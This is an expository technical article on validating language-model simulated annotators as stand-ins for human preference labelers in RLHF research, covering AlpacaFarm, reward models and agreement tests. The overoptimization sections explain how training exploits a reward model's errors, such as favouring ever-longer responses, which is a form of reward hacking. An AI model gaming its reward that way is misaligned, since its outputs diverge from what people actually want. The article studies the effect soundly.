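# Validating simulated LLM annotators as stand-ins for human preference labelers

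## What simulated preference labelers are for and what it means to validate them

A simulated annotator is a language model that reads an instruction and two responses and judges which response is better, a job usually done by people. Researchers who study how to train language models on human judgments often use simulated annotators because human judgments cost far more. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts one human comparison at about a dollar or more and one from a strong language model at less than a cent. The saving is worthwhile only if experiments that use the simulated labels give the results they would have given with human labels. Validating a simulated annotator means checking this, and the check has several parts because a model can match people's individual verdicts and still lead an experiment to the wrong result.

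### From preference labels to a trained model

Preference training begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers usually teach it to do so by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. This approach is limited because someone has to write the examples, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct response. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book.

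The next stage therefore uses comparisons. The SFT model produces two responses to the same instruction, an annotator picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, while another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer.

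Labels cover only the pairs that someone has compared, while a model in training keeps writing new responses. Developers therefore fit a reward model, typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that returns a single number. That number, $r(x,y)$, scores response $y$ to instruction $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the labels. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

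$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all labeled pairs. If the reward model scores the preferred response in a pair three points higher than the other, that pair's term in this average is about 0.05. If it scores the preferred response three points lower, the term is about 3.05.

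The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its output. The amount of disagreement among annotators affects both the order of the scores and how far apart they are. If annotators split 73 to 27 on a pair, the best-fitting gap is one point. If they all agree, the best-fitting gap is as wide as the model allows.

The next step is to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses from the SFT model, scores them all and returns the highest scorer. This leaves the model unchanged but requires more computation each time it is used. Expert iteration instead trains the model, running best-of-n on new instructions and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model in many small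 steps. In each step, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Other methods train on the labels directly, without a separate reward model.

### Overoptimization and the KL penalty

A reward model is an estimate built from a limited set of comparisons, and optimizing against it exploits its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of labeled pairs in which the longer answer is always better. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and training then makes responses longer than any for which that pattern held. Quality as rated by the true judge rises at first and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Overoptimization is the phase after quality peaks.

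This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized model can score well on new instructions too. Lambert attributes the problem to the measure, which no longer matches what people wanted.

To say how hard someone has optimized, researchers usually report the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and its starting point, a measure of how far the probabilities of its responses have shifted. For best-of-n it follows from n alone:

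$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is about 1.8 for best-of-16 and about 5.9 for best-of-1,024. PPO has no such formula, so researchers estimate its divergence from samples. PPO also tends to have a much higher KL divergence for the same gain, which makes KL a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

The same quantity supplies the usual brake. A KL penalty subtracts from each response's reward a charge for departing from the starting model:

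$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the model it started from and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as probable, the reward drops by about $2.3\beta$. The average log ratio over the model's own responses is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{init}}$.

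The KL penalty is only a limited remedy for overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping, since true quality at a given KL distance was the same with or without it, although they warn that this result may depend on training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, could eliminate the decline in true quality with a penalty alone, but only one strong enough to limit performance considerably. Anyone training with a KL penalty still needs to know roughly where true quality peaks, and will be misled if a simulation puts the peak in the wrong place.

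### Three jobs for a language model that labels preferences

The same prompt, sent to the same language model, can serve three different purposes, and an annotator that works well for one may work poorly for another.

In a research simulation, the annotator replaces people so that researchers can find out which training method would work best on human labels. They may never deploy the models they train. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that trains and evaluates models on labels from prompted language models, to reach conclusions about algorithms and settings that carry over to human feedback. They state that producing a good model is not the goal. An annotator used this way has to resemble people, including their faults. If human labelers contradict one another and their contradictions make PPO go wrong after a certain number of steps, clean labels will make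 PPO look safer than it is.

By contrast, a developer who needs labels to train a model for release wants them to have little noise. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a language model chooses which of two responses better fits a written principle, and nobody adds errors to its choices. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Low noise is useful for training a deployed model, though bias is a concern, but in a simulation both make the labels less like human ones. These goals conflict in practice. Dubois and colleagues found that labels from their more humanlike annotators produced worse models than labels from a single consistent one.

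The last use of simulated annotators is scoring finished models. An annotator compares each model's responses with those of a fixed reference model, and the win rate is the share of instructions on which it prefers the tested model. Random errors do little harm because only the average matters. Reversing a quarter of the verdicts at random turns a win rate of 60% into 55% and leaves 50% unchanged, so the gap between models shrinks but their order stays the same, given enough instructions. A consistent bias does not average out. For example, an annotator that favors long responses will raise the win rate of every model that writes at length.

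AlpacaFarm uses language models both to produce training labels and to score the results. A method that exploits a quirk in the training labels will also score well if the evaluation has the same quirk, and only human judges can expose this.

### Gold reward models and imperfect teachers

Preference experiments without people can also use a reward model instead of a prompted language model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized against them with best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold score during optimization. With human judges, each measurement would have required a new round of labeling.

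This density of measurement let them fit curves. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from the penalty's) depending on such things as the size of the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then turns down. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to n = 60,000, so the fit at the far end was a real prediction.

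A gold reward model's score defines quality within the experiment, so the model cannot be wrong about quality and need not resemble any person. Such an experiment supports a general account of what happens when someone optimizes an imperfect copy of a judge. A simulated annotator can be wrong because it stands in for particular people outside the simulation, who remain the standard. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold-model results might not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models correlate strongly with one another, and that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually intend.

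Their labels also contained no disagreement. Coste and colleagues repeated the design both with the original labels and with 25% of them reversed. They chose 25% to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree, so the reversals bring the gold setup somewhat closer to a simulation of people. The basic design is still in use. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to label data for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

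Researchers were adding human faults to artificial feedback before either line of work began. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained translation systems on ratings computed with sentence-level BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. They distorted the ratings by rounding them to a few steps (as a star scale does), adding random variation, and skewing them toward harshness or generosity. They fitted the random variation to data in which several crowdworkers had rated each of 7,200 translations. The crowdworkers agreed fairly well on very good and very bad translations but much less on those in between, where a translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80.

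Random variation reduced the improvement from training the most. At the level found in people, it shrank the gain by about 30%, while rounding to six or more steps did not reduce it. The paper's introduction describes performance under realistic noise as not significantly degraded. That description fits the total score better than the gain, which is what matters when comparing training methods. On German to English, training added about 2.8 points to a base of 38, so losing 30% of the gain lowers the total by less than one point.

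*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) did something similar for simulated robots that learn to walk or press buttons. Earlier work had used a perfect teacher, which always preferred the behavior with the higher true reward. B-Pref adds five teachers with one fault each. One chooses at random with odds that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, one reverses 10% of its answers, one skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and one calls close pairs a tie. The two learning methods tested did reasonably well with the teachers that skipped pairs or called ties, and on one hard task did even better than with the perfect teacher, but they often did poorly when labels could be wrong. Lee and colleagues based the faults on general knowledge about human judgment and did not fit them to recorded choices, so the benchmark can show that a method is fragile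 but not how well it would work with actual people.

### Four tests of a simulator

The most common test measures how often the simulated annotator chooses the response that people chose. A second checks whether simulated labels vary as human labels do, both between annotators and when the same annotator judges again. A third trains several methods on simulated labels and again on human labels, then compares the two rankings of the methods. The last continues optimization past the useful range and checks whether quality starts to decline at about the same point with both kinds of label. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 automatic and human judges for robots and finds three of these tests: agreement with human labels, the performance of the policy that the judge trains, and behavior when a policy exploits the judge. Simulated annotators must also match human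 variability because they are meant to imitate people.

High agreement with people isn't evidence that an annotator varies as they do, and can even be evidence against it. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response in every pair. Two people picked at random will give the same label 58% of the time. An annotator that always picks the majority's favorite never varies, but it will match a random person 70% of the time, more often than people match one another.

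The right amount of variability also does not guarantee the right ranking. Two annotators can depart from the human majority equally often and still rank methods differently. One that departs at random narrows the gaps between methods but keeps their order, while one that departs only in favor of longer responses can put a wordy method above a better one. The ranking depends on whether the errors correlate with the differences between the methods. Conversely, a simulator with mediocre agreement on single labels may still rank methods correctly, because a win rate averages over hundreds of instructions.

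Finally, a correct ranking usually compares each method at one chosen setting, so it gives little information about other settings. In the best-of-n formula above, the term that bends the curve down grows with the square of $d$, so two annotators can produce nearly the same results under light optimization and very different ones under heavy optimization. Dubois and colleagues saw this problem when they used a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator. It agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but it showed no decline where human labels did. A researcher who relied on it would have kept optimizing long after human judges began to see the responses get worse.

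## How AlpacaFarm builds annotators that disagree like people

Dubois and colleagues suspected that the single GPT-4 prompt showed no overoptimization because its labels varied too little, so they added variety in two ways. Each label comes from one of 13 simulated annotators, to imitate the differences between people. The simulator also reverses a quarter of the training labels at random, to imitate how one person would judge the same pair differently on another day.

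### One comparison from start to finish

The instructions come from Alpaca, a Stanford dataset of 52,000 instructions with example responses. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 of these examples to get their supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They set aside another 10,000 instructions for preference labels, 20,000 for methods such as PPO that need unlabeled instructions, and 2,000 for tuning.

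For each of the 10,000 preference instructions, the SFT model writes two responses at temperature 1. This means it samples each word in proportion to its probability, rather than always taking the most probable word as it would at temperature 0. If the instruction asks for the five most common causes of stress, one response might name all five in a single sentence and the other might explain each at length. Some pairs differ only in punctuation, but the annotator must still choose one response.

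The simulator shuffles the two responses before showing them to an annotator, because the simulated annotators often favored whichever response came first. Shuffling gives each response an equal chance of benefiting from this bias, so the bias adds random variation instead of a consistent error, though individual labels remain uncorrected.

Next, the simulator picks one of the 13 annotators. Each is a prompt with guidelines, usually some worked examples, and then the comparison to judge. Each prompt has two versions, one for instructions that come with a separate input, such as a sentence to rewrite, and one for those that don't.

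The reply then has to contain a clear choice, and ChatGPT's often did not. It would answer "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences" even when the prompt told it to choose. Dubois and colleagues remedied this by lowering the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both" and raising that of the expected answers. They also asked for a structured reply with a short explanation and a true-or-false field for whether the first response was better. The crowdworkers also had to choose, since they had no option for a tie.

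The simulator uses the parsed choice as the preference label when it scores a finished model, but may randomly reverse that choice when the label is for training.

### The pool of 13

Five of the 13 annotators run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model that follows instructions. Annotators that share a model differ mainly in their prompts, which vary in the number of worked examples, the answer format and the number of comparisons per query. The GPT-4 prompts include up to five comparisons so that they can share one set of worked examples. One GPT-4 prompt tells the model to prefer long responses, and another tells it to prefer short ones. All the annotators run at temperature 1, so the same prompt can produce a different answer when the same pair is repeated.

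Dubois and colleagues wrote these prompts at different stages of the project, and none of them represents a particular person. There is also less variety than you might expect from 13 annotators. The team measured how often each pair of annotators agreed and found that the annotators clustered by model, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. About a third of the time, two random draws from the pool use the same model, which makes their labels more likely to agree.

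AlpacaFarm compares the pool with a single GPT-4 annotator that uses one of the pool's GPT-4 prompts, with five comparisons per query, but runs at temperature 0 without added noise. This annotator is meant to give the same answer whenever it gets the same query, although reordering the responses can still change its verdict. The comparison helps show what the pool's added variety does, but the results could also differ because the pool includes models weaker than GPT-4.

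### How the simulator reverses a quarter of the labels

To reverse 25% of labels, AlpacaFarm gives each training pair a 50% chance of being labeled by an annotator and a 50% chance of being labeled by a fair coin toss. The coin toss differs from the label the annotator would have given half the time, so a quarter of all labels end up reversed. This is cheaper than buying every label and then switching a random quarter, because about half the pairs don't need an annotator.

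The two procedures give the same probabilities. If the evaluation pool would choose a response with probability $p$, the noisy pool chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}\,p + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{p}{2}$$

The left side describes the coin tosses, and the middle describes reversing a quarter of purchased labels. Only half of the labels require a query, so 1,000 training labels cost $6 instead of $12.

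The flip rate is the same however hard the comparison is. Under the formula, a pair on which the pool splits evenly stays at 50%, but a pair on which every annotator agrees drops from 100% to 75%, so even an obviously worse response wins a quarter of the time. Dubois and colleagues chose 25% because it was the smallest rate they tried that produced overoptimization. They did not base it on a measurement of how often people contradict themselves.

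AlpacaFarm leaves out the random label flips when it scores finished models, since the noise would only narrow the gaps between them. If the gaps were halved, it would take about four times as many instructions to tell two models apart. The evaluation uses 805 instructions from five public test sets and compares each model's response with one from Davinci003.

The reference model, Davinci003, also powers four of the annotators. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favor responses from the model they run on. Any favoritism toward Davinci003 should lower the win rates of all the LLaMA-based models by similar amounts, so it matters little when comparing training methods. Favoritism is more of a concern when the same evaluation is used to rank GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which also power annotators.

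### The people the pool imitates

The human labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 workers a qualification test of 25 comparisons. The five student authors had all labeled a larger set of pairs, and the test used pairs on which most of them agreed. Dubois and colleagues hired the 16 workers who matched the authors' answers more than 70% of the time.

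During the main task, AlpacaFarm also compared each worker's labels with GPT-4's. One worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the others, so AlpacaFarm dropped that worker and deleted their labels. This would leave 15 workers, but the paper's discussion of its limitations lists 13.

The guidelines asked workers to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which response they personally preferred. Workers could mark a response as better or only slightly better, but were asked to use "slightly" as rarely as possible. About 18% of the labels were "slightly better", and Dubois and colleagues gave them the same weight as the others in training.

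Workers received $0.25 per pair, and their median pay came to $21 an hour. At that rate a worker judged about 84 pairs an hour, or one every 43 seconds. The total cost was about $300 per 1,000 labels:

| Source of labels | Cost per 1,000 labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $300 | training and evaluation |
| Evaluation pool | $12 | evaluation |
| Noisy pool | $6 | training |

Dubois and colleagues estimate that a whole experiment costs $70 and takes hours with simulated labels, compared with $3,150 and days with human ones. At these prices, 10,000 training labels and one round of evaluation would cost about $70.

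The screening affects what the simulator has to imitate. The guidelines invited workers to follow their own taste, but the test had already removed more than half of the candidates for disagreeing with five students. The remaining workers probably disagreed with one another less than an unscreened group would. If so, an unscreened group would need a noisier simulator, and a flip rate that suits these workers could be wrong for other people.

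Dropping a worker for disagreeing with GPT-4 makes the human labels look more like the simulated ones, because GPT-4 supplies five of the 13 annotators and the single-annotator comparison. The worker's 50% agreement was a good reason for suspicion, since choosing at random would produce the same rate. But a careful person with unusual preferences could also score 50%, so agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show which kind of worker this was. Removing one worker probably had little effect on the overall results, but in a larger study the same rule would make a simulator look better each time it removed someone.

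Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of workers is a further limitation. If 13 people labeled the 10,000 training pairs, each labeled about 770 on average. One person's habits could then show up in the reward model, and a simulator that matched these labels perfectly would reproduce those habits too.

### Noise that depends on the pair

AlpacaFarm flips labels at the same rate for easy and hard comparisons. Other simulators make the label less predictable when the two responses are close in quality. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), using a reward model instead of prompted annotators. They built the model on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained it on real human feedback. It scores both responses, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference in scores into a probability that one response is preferred, and the label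 is drawn at random with that probability.

All the variability in this design comes from the random draw, and it shrinks as the gap between the scores grows. With a gap of 0.2 points, the lower-scoring response wins about 45% of the time. With a gap of three points, it wins about 5% of the time, whereas with AlpacaFarm's flips it would win at least 25% of the time.

The simulator has only one set of scores, however, so it has no separate annotators with different tastes. If it gives a response a 70% chance of being preferred, the labels look the same whether 70% of people always prefer it or everyone prefers it 70% of the time.

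Asghari and colleagues used the simulator to test ways of learning from fewer labels. Their best algorithm selects for labeling the pairs on which its estimates are most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. To score the trained models, they averaged the simulator's probabilities over 1,000 prompts instead of sampling choices from them. Like AlpacaFarm, they kept the random noise in training and removed it from evaluation.

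They argue that the results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models in training, so its choices are too complex for those models to copy easily. AlpacaFarm likewise assumes an annotator much more capable than the model it trains. But size does not make the noise realistic. The simulator draws its choices from the same Bradley-Terry formula that the learning algorithm assumes, which gives the algorithm an advantage it might not have with people. This matters especially for an algorithm that selects its own questions, because how much labeling it saves depends on how reliable the answers are. The experiment included no new human labels to check this.

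### A setting for how consistent the annotator is

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, needed simulated annotators for a different purpose. They had designed a screen that breaks long responses into short individual claims, and they wanted to know when this would help people compare them. A language model scored the helpfulness of each text from 0 to 1, and the probability of choosing response A over response B was

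$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta s(A)}}{e^{\beta s(A)} + e^{\beta s(B)}}$$

where $s$ is the score and $\beta$, which they call rationality, sets how closely choices follow the scores. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with every score multiplied by $\beta$. Suppose two responses score 0.8 and 0.6. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss, at $\beta = 2$ the better response wins 60% of the time, and at $\beta = 10$ it wins 88%.

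The experimenter sets the amount of variability here, and can therefore simulate a range of annotators without claiming that any one value is right for people. Shi and colleagues ran the simulation on 50 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. When $\beta$ was below 2, every version that used separate claims matched the dataset's labels more often than a comparison of full texts did. They concluded that the screen would help uncertain annotators most.

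An inconsistency in the paper weakens that conclusion. The text describes a response's score as an average over its claims, but the formulas sum the claims' scores. If the experiment used sums, the scores would usually be further apart, so the same $\beta$ would produce fewer random choices. The versions with separate claims would then look more accurate at low $\beta$ even if splitting the text did not improve judgment.

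Shi and colleagues then tested the screen with 160 people, who matched the dataset's labels 66.3% of the time with it and 61.6% without it. The gain rose to 6.4 points when they excluded the answers participants were most certain about. The simulation had therefore correctly predicted the direction of the effect. Shi and colleagues point out that it could not show how people read, because people concentrate on some claims and skip others, while the simulated annotators weighted every comparison equally.

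### Imitating one person at a time

A simulator can also take its variability from differences between real people. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 professional annotators at Amazon. To simulate an annotator, they showed a language model one to eight of that person's past judgments and asked it to judge a new pair as that person would. Some prompts also included the person's spoken explanation of each past judgment or a record of their clicks and scrolling. The method adds no random flips, so two simulated people differ mainly because their examples differ. Other simulators give the model a written description of a person instead of past choices.

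PersonaJudge also allows neutral answers, which AlpacaFarm rules out. The question of whether the person would have any preference comes before the question of which response they would choose. The human annotators were neutral in 44% of comparisons about harmlessness and 31% of those about helpfulness. The language models were neutral in at most 4% of cases without examples and in 10% to 20% with them, still far below the human rate. Forcing a choice, as AlpacaFarm does with both people and models, hides this difference and makes some indifference look like disagreement.

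Past judgments capture only part of what makes a person distinctive. The best-performing setup that He and colleagues recommend matched people's own three-way labels less than 60% of the time. The method also requires human labels from everyone it simulates. Spoken explanations improved the simulation most, but they took about five minutes per comparison, while the judgment itself took less than a minute.

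## How well simulated labels agree with human labels

The simplest check on a simulated annotator is to give it pairs that people have already labeled and count how often it makes the same choice. Dubois and colleagues used the majority vote of three crowdworkers as the standard. The evaluation pool matched that vote on 65% of pairs, and a fourth crowdworker matched it on 66%. One of the pool's GPT-4 prompts, used alone, matched it on 68%.

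The noisy pool scores lower because the simulator reverses a quarter of its labels. If 65% of labels match the majority before the flips, about 57.5% match afterwards. Dubois and colleagues argue that the noisy pool represents people no less faithfully, because the flips favor neither response and so don't change the underlying preference. If they are right, the agreement rate is a poor measure of realism, because the annotator they built to resemble people during training scores lowest.

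### Why matching a person is a low bar

The fourth crowdworker matched the majority on 66% of pairs, only 16 points above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Two annotators can match the majority equally often and still judge very differently from each other. Suppose each differs from the majority on 34 of 100 pairs. If those pairs never overlap, the two annotators disagree with each other on 68 pairs and agree on only 32.

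An annotator may be able to score above 66%, and how far above depends on how human disagreement is spread over the pairs. Suppose people split in the same proportion on every pair. A figure of 66% then implies that about 74% of people favor the more popular response, and an annotator that always picked that response would match the majority of three people 83% of the time. Now suppose instead that people all agree on about a third of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. No annotator can then beat 66%, because chance decides the majority on every evenly split pair. A score of 65% would therefore be well below the maximum in the first case but close to it in the second.

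### Bias and variance

AlpacaFarm therefore separates two ways in which an annotator can differ from people. For annotator bias, Dubois and colleagues collected four labels per pair from each source and counted how often the majority of the simulated labels differed from the majority of the human ones. For annotator variance, they held out one of a source's four labels and counted how often it differed from the majority of the other three. This invented example has three pairs, with responses A and B:

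| Pair | Four people | Four simulated labels | Majorities differ? | Human labels that differ from the other three | Simulated labels that differ from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A B | A A A A | no | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | A A A A | B B B A | yes | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | B B B A | B B B B | no | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The simulator's bias is 1/3, and its variance is 1/12, compared with 2/12 for human labelers. The simulator is more consistent than the human labelers overall, but not on pair 2, where its majority label differs from theirs.

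In AlpacaFarm, the variance was 0.10 for the single GPT-4 annotator, 0.26 for the evaluation pool, 0.35 for people and 0.43 for the noisy pool. Apart from rounding, the human figure reflects the same information as the 66% agreement rate, since both come from comparing one person with three others. Every prompt in the pool had a variance below 0.2 when used alone, so mixing them increased the variance.

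Dubois and colleagues describe their annotators as close to the human variance of 0.35, but the evaluation pool's variance is 0.09 lower and the noisy pool's is 0.08 higher. Under the two patterns of disagreement described above, flipping roughly 11% to 15% of the pool's labels would match the human variance. They chose 25% because it produced overoptimization, but whether variance causes overoptimization is a separate question.

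Bias is harder to interpret. It was 0.38 for the evaluation pool, 0.35 for the noisy pool and 0.33 for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. People have a bias of zero by definition, because the measure compares their majority with itself. But with only four votes, a new group of people would often reach a different majority. If ties are broken at random, the same two patterns of disagreement imply that this second group would have a measured bias between 0.28 and 0.34. Much of the simulators' apparent bias could therefore come from the small number of votes. The noisy pool's lower score also suggests sampling error, since random flips should make a majority less like the human one. Differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between annotators probably mean little.

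### Shared tastes and separate faults

Dubois and colleagues also checked whether people and simulated annotators favor the same features. People chose the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. People chose responses containing lists 69% of the time and simulated annotators 63%. The length averages rule out a much stronger preference for long responses in the simulated annotators than in people, but they don't show that both groups chose the longer response in the same pairs.

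Unlike the human annotators, the simulated ones favored the first response shown and responses from the model they ran on. Because AlpacaFarm shuffles the responses, the bias toward the first one raises the measured variance. This brings the variance closer to the human figure, but the cause differs from whatever makes people disagree. The bias toward an annotator's own model should matter little in the training labels, because both responses come from the same LLaMA model.

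The length figures also help show why it matters which pairs an annotator gets wrong. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 62 of 100 pairs, and two annotators each disagree with them on 34 pairs, which is 66% agreement. One annotator errs at random and picks the longer response in about 54 pairs. The other errs only where people preferred the shorter response, so it picks the longer one in 96.

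Random errors weaken the preference signal in the random annotator's labels, but with more labels these errors increasingly cancel out, and a reward model trained on the labels can still learn which responses people prefer. A reward model trained on the other annotator's labels learns to favor the longer response nearly always, and more labels only strengthen that bias. Comparing length preferences would expose this annotator, but the same problem can arise with a feature that nobody has thought to measure, such as a confident tone.

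### Models agree with one another more than people do

Using several models might seem a good way to avoid shared errors. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, a method for generating preference data, compared the labels of three PhD students and six language models on 300 pairs of responses to Chinese prompts. The models came from six different companies. Averaging the agreement rates for every pair of annotators gives:

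| Annotators compared | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% | 78% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90–96% | 93% |

Two of the three students agreed with each of the six models more often than with either of the other students. Jin and colleagues take the high agreement between people and models as a sign that the models' labels are reliable. The bottom row is a concern for simulation, because a pool built from these six models would have little of the variety found even among three students with similar backgrounds.

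The models may agree so closely because they share mistakes or because they all correctly predict the popular choice. In the second case, any student who departs from the popular choice will disagree with all six models. Comparing annotators two at a time cannot show which explanation is right. The models are also consistent partly because each one judged every pair in both orders and Jin and colleagues averaged the scores, which removes much of the order effect that adds variance in AlpacaFarm.

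Agreement is much lower when models imitate particular people instead. In PersonaJudge, He and colleagues gave language models examples of one person's past judgments and scored the models' predictions against that person's own labels. "Neutral" was a third option, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Without examples, the models averaged 45% on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. The recommended setup, with eight past judgments and the person's spoken reasons for them, reached 58% and 56%.

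Some of that gain comes from knowing the individual. Across the setups tested, examples from the right person gave accuracy 3 to 4 points higher than examples from someone else. But on average the method did not significantly beat always predicting that person's most frequent label. He and colleagues also looked at the roughly one-fifth of judgments in which a person departed from the majority of three annotators. The method predicted about 36% of these correctly. They point out that a predictor based on the majority would score zero on these cases, but a random guess would score 33%. People who often departed from the consensus were also harder to simulate. The method is therefore weakest on the judgments that matter most if a simulator's variety is to reflect real differences between people.

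### What human labels add to a reward model

Labels can also be compared by how well reward models trained on them perform. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building a large preference dataset at Skywork AI. They started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset, added pairs screened by either language models or people, and measured the change in its average score on reward-model benchmarks. Screening by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while screening by people raised it by 2.3. When the language models were shown similar pairs that people had already labeled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with screening by language models alone.

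A second experiment weakens this evidence against replacing people, because the gain from human labels varied widely with what the annotators were given. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. With added notes on the type of task and the qualities a good answer should have, the gain was 1.1 points. Under the full procedure, which required a search engine for factual claims and allowed help from advanced language models, it was 3.2 points. The gain of 0.4 could be chance, since the three groups of pairs used in this experiment had themselves produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart.

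AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers resemble the annotators in the 0.4-point condition, since they judged each pair in well under a minute from the instruction and the two responses. The annotators with the large advantage in the Skywork experiments had tools, written guidance and time. Several of the benchmarks also reward correct answers to mathematics or coding problems, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the labels are closer to ordinary people's preferences. A simulator of hurried crowdworkers should reproduce their mistakes, but a measure that rewards better labels would penalize it for doing so.

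### Statistical tests for replacing an annotator

Agreement rates alone don't establish when a model is close enough to people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that needs at least three people and, they suggest, 50 to 100 labeled items. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with everyone else. Suppose three people choose A, A and B, and the model chooses A. When the test leaves out the person who chose B, the model wins because both remaining people chose A. When it leaves out someone who chose A, the model and that person tie because they chose the same label.

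For each person $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both. The model beats person $j$ if the data show, at the usual level of statistical significance, that

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. After a correction for running several tests at once, the model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

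The study tested six models on ten datasets. The dataset closest to preference labeling was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with language models. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, but no model beat even one expert in the main results. Each expert had labeled only about 82 items, and most items had about two labels, so the test had little data. A model may fail because it is worse than people or because there are too few labels to show that it is good enough.

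Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their measure always predicts the majority label. The measure therefore suits a researcher who wants one good label per item, but it penalizes a realistic simulator. With two options and three remaining people, the difference between $\rho_j^h$ and $\rho_j^f$ equals the difference between the person's and the model's agreement with the majority. By AlpacaFarm's figures, the evaluation pool's agreement is one point lower than a crowdworker's, well within the ten-point allowance. The noisy pool's is about 8.5 points lower, and it would need thousands of pairs to pass. A consistent GPT-4 prompt with 68% agreement would pass most easily.

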